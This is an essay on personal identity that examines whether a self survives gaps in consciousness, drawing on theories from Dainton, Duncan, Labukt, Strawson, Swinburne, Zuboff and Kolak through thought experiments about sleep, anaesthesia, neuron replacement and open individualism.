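Carl can at least say that Dan's experience will follow directly from his own. Someone about to have a general anaesthetic can't say this about the person who will wake up afterwards, because her experience will stop for some hours, breaking the chain of overlapping experiences that makes up her stream. If a self lasts only as long as its stream, the patient never wakes up, and somebody else wakes in her bed with her memories. Something similar would happen to most of us every night during dreamless sleep.

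Perhaps experience doesn't stop during these periods. *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?* describes patients under light anaesthesia who can sometimes hold a conversation in hand signals but later deny that they were ever awake. So, as with Clive Wearing, remembering no experience is weak evidence that there was none. Some philosophers think that even dreamless sleep includes a very simple kind of experience. But our survival doesn't seem to depend on whether they are right. If researchers proved that sleepers feel nothing for two hours a night, hardly anyone would conclude that the sleepers had died.

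### Intact, second-order and defective capacities

Most defenders of the phenomenal approach say that a self lasts as long as its capacity for consciousness, so it can survive periods without experience. Duncan's evidence that we survive such periods is "I took a nap today and made it through." He says that someone has the capacity if, given her parts and their arrangement, she is conscious or would be if stimulated appropriately. The word "appropriately" is needed because someone might be able to make a desk conscious by rearranging its atoms, and we wouldn't say that the desk had the capacity all along. Duncan therefore excludes any intervention that adds or removes parts directly responsible for consciousness, or that rearranges them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes. Alarm clocks, cold water and CPR count as appropriate stimulation, but a transplant of those parts doesn't.

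Other defenders have proposed weaker requirements, which gives three versions of the capacity:

- **Intact.** The brain will produce experience when something triggers it, as a sleeper's brain will.
- **Second-order.** The brain can't produce experience now, but it will regain an intact capacity if left to itself under normal conditions.
- **Defective.** The brain can't produce experience, but it could after fairly minor alterations, whoever makes them.

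Duncan requires an intact capacity. Dainton and Bayne proposed the second-order version, and Dainton later suggested the defective one as a further option.

The theory also needs a relation that connects last night's capacity with this morning's. For Dainton, two capacities belong to the same self if they would have produced co-conscious experiences had they been active. If an alarm had rung at any point in the night, the sleeper would have heard one continuous ring, so her capacity at the start of the ring is connected with her capacity a moment later. A chain of such connections runs from evening to morning even if no alarm rings.

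William Uzgalis, reviewing Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self*, objects that many people may have the same range of potential experiences, so having that range can't determine which of them you are in the morning. The chain of possible rings answers this objection, because a ring that begins in your hearing wouldn't continue in your neighbour's. But the chain depends on facts about what *would* have happened, which presumably hold because of what your brain is like. So although the theory defines the capacity by the experiences it can produce, the self's survival overnight depends on something other than experience.

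### Whether a capacity is enough

Labukt (2023) argues in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity* that people find the phenomenal approach convincing because they think about uninterrupted streams of consciousness, and that the approach is much less convincing when it relies on a mere capacity for consciousness. In his first case, *The Conspiracy*, aliens anaesthetise you and Barack Obama. They destroy your body and all of your brain except the neurons that give you the capacity for consciousness, which they keep in a vat. Then they replace the corresponding neurons in Obama's brain with yours. A few hours later, someone wakes up and reminisces about being re-elected as president.

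On all three versions, this person is you, because your capacity was intact throughout. Labukt expects more people to doubt this than to doubt that you would survive if you stayed conscious throughout the operation. Yet it would be surprising if an ordinary anaesthetic made a survivable operation fatal, so we should probably give the same answer in both cases.

A defender can start from the conscious case and conclude that you survive the unconscious one too. Peter Unger reasons in the other direction, because he thinks that consciousness distracts us and that we should trust our judgement about cases without it. Duncan has a better reply to Unger than most, because he doesn't rely on intuitions about such cases. If he is right that we are directly aware of lasting through a thought, that awareness isn't a distraction. But it is no evidence about the hours when we aren't thinking, so he still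 has to argue separately that a capacity for experience is enough for us to survive them.

In each of the next three cases, aliens destroy all the neurons that produce your experience and replace them with perfect copies. McMahan also defends a version of the phenomenal approach, but he thinks you survive a complete replacement only if it happens much more slowly.

| Case | Your experience | How the aliens replace the neurons | Dainton and Duncan | McMahan |
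|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal Replacement 1 | None | One at a time, over ten seconds | You survive | You don't |
| Phenomenal Replacement 2 | None | All at once, after a gap of ten seconds | You don't | You don't |
| Phenomenal Replacement 3 | A continuous taste of chocolate | One at a time, over ten seconds | You survive | You don't |

Labukt can't believe that the difference between the first two cases matters to him. In the first, the new neurons are connected to the old ones for a few seconds, and consciousness remains possible throughout, but nobody experiences anything. He would be equally worried about both procedures, which favours McMahan. In the third case, however, he finds it very tempting to think that he would go along with the taste of chocolate. He adds that such a replacement could be happening to you as you read, and asks whether you would really be gone in a few seconds.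 This favours Dainton and Duncan.

If we accepted both reactions by saying that you survive a rapid replacement only while you are awake, dozing off halfway through would kill you, which is hard to believe. So every version has to reject one of the reactions. Dainton and Duncan can say that whether a replacement is gradual often matters for other things. A choir that replaces its singers one by one is still the same choir, whereas one that disbands and then reforms with new singers may not be. This makes their verdict on the first case coherent, but Labukt is worried about whether he has reason to fear the procedure, and few people care about their own survival in the way they care about a choir's.

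### Whether a capacity is necessary

Labukt then asks whether a self must have the capacity for experience at every moment. In four more cases, you have your tonsils removed and feel nothing during the operation. Something goes wrong with the part of your brain that produces consciousness, but you wake up at the usual time with the same matter in the same arrangement as before.

1. The surgeon accidentally gives you a drug that makes small changes to that part, so that it couldn't produce consciousness even without the anaesthetic. Your brain releases a chemical that reverses the changes.
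2. The drug does the same damage, but your brain can't repair it. The surgeon quickly gives you a chemical that does.
3. The surgeon points his laser at the wrong place and leaves that part of your brain only slightly closer to producing consciousness than your liver is. A machine then puts everything back, atom for atom.
4. The surgeon thinks a demon lives in that part of your brain. He removes it and dissolves it in a tank of acid, and the machine rebuilds it from the same particles.

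| Case | Intact capacity required | Second-order capacity enough | Defective capacity enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsillectomy 1 | You don't survive | You survive | You survive |
| Tonsillectomy 2 | You don't survive | You don't survive | You survive |
| Tonsillectomy 3 | You don't survive | You don't survive | You don't survive |
| Tonsillectomy 4 | You don't survive | You don't survive | You don't survive |

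If survival requires an intact capacity, the surgeon in the first case kills you, and a new person then comes into existence in what used to be your brain. Labukt finds this incredible, as Dainton and Bayne did in a similar case. Real comas raise the same problem, since some probably involve damage to the parts of the brain that produce consciousness, so that no stimulation would wake the patient until the damage heals. Families still take the patient who wakes up to be the same person, whichever parts were damaged.

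Duncan accepts that a person who loses the capacity for experience ceases to exist, even if the capacity later returns. In his example, Aurora loses the capacity after a brain injury, her brain heals, and a woman called Aurora* wakes up. He holds that they are different people, because he denies that anyone can go out of existence and come back. But this fits poorly with his reasons for thinking that we survive a nap, which are that nearly everyone finds it obvious and that it is crucial to how we think about responsibility and the future. People are just as sure that we survive reversible comas. For readers who disagree about Aurora, Duncan suggests a less strict theory, which allows gaps in the chain of capacities as long as some causal dependence or overlap in parts connects the two sides.

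The second-order version gives the right answer for the first tonsillectomy but not the second, because it makes your survival depend on whether the repairing chemical came from your brain or from a syringe. Someone in a coma has as much reason to hope for a cure from a doctor as for a recovery on her own, so this seems the wrong place to draw the line between life and death.

The defective version avoids that problem, because it doesn't matter who makes the minor alterations. But the alterations in the third case are not minor, yet Labukt thinks he would survive them too, though he is less sure. A defender could say that we survive more serious damage, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between a small lesion and a tank of acid. Dainton admits there would be a wide range of borderline cases and counts this against the view. Duncan also expects borderline cases but thinks there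 is always a fact about whether someone has the capacity, so on his theory the line may exist even if we can't find it.

Labukt finds the fourth case disturbing at first, but the more he thinks about it, the less he can see what harm it does him if the particles that produce his experience spend a few minutes apart while he is unconscious anyway. A watch that a repairer has taken apart and put back together is still the same watch, and its owner doesn't care that it couldn't tell the time for an hour. Many people will find this harder to accept about themselves.

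### Damage and replacement

To explain why we survive comas and botched operations, defenders of the phenomenal approach have to be lenient about what counts as a capacity for experience. But the more lenient they are, the less plausible it is that having a capacity is enough for survival. Labukt shows this with a version of *The Conspiracy* in which the aliens also destroy much of the tissue that produces your consciousness, leaving just enough to count as a defective capacity, and then repair it with neurons from Obama's brain. All that is left of you is some damaged tissue that couldn't have supported any experience, but if defective capacities are enough for survival, you wake up as Obama. Similarly, rapid replacement looks even more like destruction if what the aliens replace is never in working order.

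The dilemma is slightly less severe than this suggests, because the two groups of cases differ in another way. Each tonsillectomy ends with your own matter back in place, whereas the modified *Conspiracy* and the replacement cases bring in new matter. So a defender could say that you can survive a lapse in your capacity, even a complete one, as long as mostly the same parts regain it. This would be one way to fill in Duncan's softer theory. It gives the answers Labukt wants in all four tonsillectomies, and it implies that you don't wake up as Obama in the modified *Conspiracy*. However, it also implies that you still do in the original *Conspiracy*, and that you don't outlast the taste of chocolate in the third replacement case.

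One can take the same idea further by dropping capacities altogether and saying that you are whoever has experiences produced by the same matter. Labukt finds the way this theory deals with breaks in consciousness quite appealing. One could say that you exist in the tank of acid, but it seems less odd to say that there is a gap in your existence, which ends when the matter produces experience again. But a human brain constantly replaces its molecules, and most of the matter now producing your experience will probably have left your brain within a few months. The theory therefore implies that none of us lasts a lifetime, so you would have reason to worry for your own sake about next week's dentist appointment but not about your pension.

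The theory would contradict itself if it were revised to allow slow replacement. Suppose that aliens collect the old matter as it leaves your brain over several years, then reassemble it in a new body. The person in the new body would be you because the same matter is producing experience again, and the person in your old body would be you because the replacement was slow. But they are two different people, so they can't both be you. This case is like Carl's division, except that one of the two has been living your life all along.

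A defender of the phenomenal approach might find it simpler to say that experience determines who you are while you are awake and that your body does so while you are asleep. *Asymmetric Personal Identity* suggests something like this for psychological theories, on which sameness of body settles who a sleepwalker is only as an "extension by courtesy". But if surgeons moved the part of your brain that produces consciousness while you slept, your body would be in one bed and your capacity for consciousness in another, and the theory would need a rule for which of them to follow. That rule can't come from experience, because you had none while you slept.

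### Selves that last only as long as an experience

All of these repairs add something to experience. The most direct way to avoid them is to deny that a self survives periods without experience. Galen Strawson does this by holding that a thin subject exists only while there is experience. If experience is what makes something a self, and there is no experience between midnight and one o'clock, then nothing that exists during that hour is a self. Anything that lasts the hour, such as a brain, an animal or a capacity, lasts because of something other than experience. Strawson's view therefore relies most purely on experience, and it doesn't have to settle the cases involving lasers or tanks of acid.

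Strawson's view implies that having your tonsils out under general anesthesia ends your existence as a self. He readily admits that this is a highly revisionist way to think about ourselves. He can soften it by pointing out that the whole human being still wakes up, and he thinks that "I" sometimes refers to that human being. He can also say that selves end often anyway, so an operation is no worse in this respect than ordinary life. But a patient who asks before surgery for strong painkillers afterward normally thinks she is looking after herself. On Strawson's view she is, as a self, arranging them for a different self that will have her body and memories.

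Strawson also appeals to how he experiences himself. In January, for example, he had no sense that the same self would give his lecture in March. Stokes, in *Crossing the bridge*, compares Strawson with Dainton, who starts from a similar interest in experience but reaches an opposite view of the self. Stokes argues that claims about who I experience myself as being and theoretical claims about identity need not be about the same thing. If so, Strawson may be right about how the future felt to him, and the same self may still have given the lecture in March.

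Johan Gustafsson suggested in 2011 that a self can survive dreamless sleep even if its survival requires actual experience. He thinks the last experience before we lose consciousness and the first one afterwards can be co-conscious despite the gap. You might hear one note before the anaesthetic takes effect and the next when you wake, and experience the second as directly following the first. Labukt grants that this may be possible but notes that Gustafsson's evidence consists of very few introspective reports. The suggestion is also hard to refute, since people who think their stream of consciousness restarted may have forgotten a dream or been too groggy to notice the connection.

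Even if Gustafsson is right about ordinary nights, his theory makes survival surprisingly fragile. Suppose that one morning your first experience lacked this connection to your previous one. You would get up, feel normal and go to work, but you would be a new person who had come into existence when the alarm rang. That is very hard to believe, and most people think this sort of break happens every night.

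### Souls and further facts

Most of Labukt's puzzles would disappear if we had souls. John Foster, one of the few defenders of the phenomenal approach to rely on souls, takes them to be simple and indivisible. Nobody can replace half of such a soul in ten seconds or dissolve it and put it back together, and it can't partly survive. If souls are also essentially capable of consciousness, no soul can temporarily lose that capacity, so the tonsillectomies can't threaten your survival. Even if a soul could lose the capacity for an hour, the experiences before and after would still belong to the same soul.

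Richard Swinburne argues for souls in a different way. Suppose that a surgeon is going to put each half of your brain into a different body, then torture one of the resulting people and reward the other. He lets you choose which one is tortured. You could know where every part of your brain will go and what each person will remember, and still not know whether *you* will be tortured. Swinburne concludes that physical and psychological continuity are evidence of your survival but don't constitute it. He thinks your survival consists in your soul's continuing to exist.

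Parfit's followers will reply that "Which one is me?" is an empty question, because you already know everything that will happen. We feel that there must be an answer, but Parfit thought this feeling comes from our false belief that we are separately existing things. So Swinburne's argument depends on whether we can trust that feeling.

In the blog post *Mineness and personal identity*, Edralis trusts the feeling but doesn't identify the further fact with a soul. Edralis thinks disputes about the identity of *persons* are mostly about how to use a word, whereas "Will that experience be mine?" must have a yes-or-no answer. On this view, my survival depends on whether there will be experiences with the "mineness" peculiar to me. I can imagine losing all my memories and still being there, and I can imagine someone with all my memories who isn't me. Edralis concludes that survival can't consist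 in psychological continuity, although such continuity may accompany or even cause it.

This inference is weak, because people can imagine things that are impossible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but all water contains hydrogen. So being able to imagine a self surviving without its memories or its brain isn't enough to show that it could.

Edralis concedes that further facts also have a practical drawback, since nobody can find out whether yesterday's experiences had the same mineness as today's, even in their own case. Locke similarly noted that, for all we know, a person's consciousness might pass from one soul to another. If your soul or your mineness changed every night, you would have the same memories and be just as confident that you were the one who went to bed. These theories therefore make your survival overnight depend on the survival of something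 undetectable.

Souls also go beyond experience. A soul has experiences, but its survival through a dreamless night isn't one of them. Edralis's mineness is supposed to be a feature of experience, but it is hard to see how it could be peculiar to one person. If what it is like to be Mick is exactly what it is like to be his duplicate Mack, then either some further fact makes one set of experiences Mick's, or the mineness in both sets is the same. Arnold Zuboff accepts the second possibility and concludes that Mick, Mack and everyone else are the same person.

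### One subject for all experience

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, begins with a thought experiment that resembles Labukt's replacement cases. A mad scientist has put your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other, and feeds both the same stimulation, so that each seems to be reading this sentence. He instantly swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. You presumably stay where you are. He then swaps the other three quarters one at a time, and none of these swaps seems to move you either. But the result is the same as if he had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, in which case you would have moved. Zuboff doesn't believe that a difference in history alone could determine whether you moved.

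His solution is that there was only one subject from the start, with one experience that occurred in two places. He compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* contains two books but only one novel, with one Huck. Cutting both copies in half and swapping the halves changes the copies but not the novel or Huck.

Zuboff next lets the experiences differ, so that one brain registers a jab in the back and the other a pleasant voice. He claims that you feel the jab and hear the voice, though not together. He adapts an example of Parfit's in which you can temporarily disconnect the two halves of your brain. You send a concert you have been longing to hear to one half and dreary study material to the other. Zuboff thinks it would be arbitrary to say that you will experience only one of them, and wrong to say that you will experience neither, so you must enjoy the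 concert and also suffer through the studying. On his view, both experiences are yours because of their *immediacy*, the first-person way in which an experience is present to whoever has it. Since all experience has immediacy, he concludes that all experience is yours and that everything that has experience is you.

Zuboff uses an analogy to explain why it seems false that immediacy alone makes an experience ours. People who had only ever seen one red object might think that being red required having that object's shape and size. Similarly, we only ever find immediacy in experiences that connect with one set of memories, so we think that those connections make an experience ours. But the fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago was yours, although you have probably forgotten it.

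If Zuboff is right, gaps in consciousness don't matter to a self's survival. The next experience is yours whenever it occurs, even a billion years later and in another body. Strawson also uses only experiential criteria but goes to the opposite extreme, because he requires experience to continue without a break. Zuboff requires only that an experience have the feature that all experiences have.

The brain exchange is less puzzling than Zuboff thinks. If two identical coins lie on a table, only their history determines which one was in your pocket yesterday. Identical subjects could also differ only in their history. On Dainton's view, your stream continues in the same place through each small swap, but when the scientist moves a whole brain, the stream moves with it. Anyone who agrees with Labukt that a few seconds of gradual replacement can't matter will find this unsatisfying, but there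 are less drastic responses than concluding that there is only one subject.

The argument from immediacy also has a gap. Two experiences can both be immediate *to the one who has them* without having the same owner, just as two red things can share a colour and still be two things. Zuboff says that he isn't identifying anyone with an abstract quality, only claiming that any being with immediate experience "has everything it takes to be you". That would follow if nothing else were needed to be you, which is the point in dispute.

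His other main argument is statistical. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* explains it with a hotel full of sleepers in separate rooms. In the easy game, the organisers wake everyone. In the hard game, they wake one sleeper at random. If you wake without knowing which game it is, you should bet on the easy one, because it made your waking far more likely. Zuboff thinks being born is similar. On the usual view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of some 200 million reached an egg, and the same had to happen for each of your ancestors. For just three conceptions, the odds are one in 200 million × 200 million × 200 million, or 8 septillion. If every conscious being is you, you were certain to exist as soon as anyone did.

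A common objection is that only people who exist can wonder about their luck, so their existence shouldn't surprise them. Zuboff replies that this explains why the person asking exists, but not why that person is *you*. The guest in his hotel example could also wonder about her luck only because she had woken up, yet she was still right to bet on the easy game.

A better objection is that nobody is waiting to be conceived, whereas the hotel has sleepers in it before the game begins, each with something to win or lose. In a forum discussion of Zuboff's argument, *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, one participant makes a related point about a version of the game in which you wake only if a thousand coin flips match a pattern assigned to you beforehand. A match would be remarkable because the pattern was set before the flips, but no earlier specification of *you* existed for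 your conception to match. Any long series of coin flips is very improbable, but it needs a special explanation only if someone had predicted it.

Zuboff's best reply is that from your own point of view there is such a specification, because it matters enormously to you that the result was you. This assumes a fact about which person is you, beyond the fact that a certain human being exists and calls herself "I". Someone who believes in Swinburne's souls may have to accept this and explain why her soul was among those that got a body. But an animalist or a follower of Dainton can deny it, and Zuboff himself calls belief in such a fact an illusion. If there is no such fact, "I exist" means only that one more conscious being exists, which is equally likely on both views.

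### Kolak's borders

Daniel Kolak calls the same view open individualism. He contrasts it with closed individualism, the ordinary view that each of us is a separate person who lasts over time, and with empty individualism, on which nobody lasts. In *Personal borders*, a chapter of *I Am You* (2004), he asks how many persons there are in the world and answers "one". He accepts that there are borders between us, such as different bodies and memories, but denies that they separate one person from another.

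Kolak supports this by going through the borders one by one. We can imagine a person whose body is different, whose memories are gone, or whose stream of consciousness has divided, and in each case some philosopher has held that this is the same person as before. If none of the borders necessarily separates persons, then none of them rules out that we are all one. But this shows at most that open individualism is possible. Being in different countries or having different hair doesn't prove that two people are distinct, since a person can travel or change their hair, but it doesn't follow that a red-haired woman in Oslo and a black-haired man in Lima are one person.

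Kolak describes the single subject, in a passage that Edralis quotes, as "the featureless form of consciousness". *Counting subjects* counters that such a form isn't an object or a substance, so we can't count it, and saying that there is one makes no more sense than saying that there are many. This resembles Krueger's complaint about Zahavi's minimal self, that a form everyone shares can't make an experience *mine*. Zuboff and Kolak agree that such a form can't distinguish my experiences from yours, and conclude that there is no distinction, but one could equally look for the distinction somewhere else.

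Zuboff concludes from the one-subject view that self-interest should extend to all conscious organisms, since every pain is as much yours as your own toothache. Some people will welcome this, but it also removes the difference between a surgeon who hurts herself to spare a patient and one who hurts the patient to spare herself, because in both cases one person is choosing which of her own pains to have. We usually think it matters that the first surgeon agreed to be hurt and the second surgeon's patient did not.

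People who accept Zuboff's view would still need to ask the ordinary question of what it takes for a particular life to continue. Zuboff grants that the concert and the studying stay unconnected, and that what you can remember reaches no further than your own nervous system. A patient who fears she won't wake up after her operation won't feel better when she hears that the patient in the next bed will, even if she believes she is also that patient. She wants the life she can remember and has plans for to continue. To say what that requires, we would have to go back to capacities, brains and memories.
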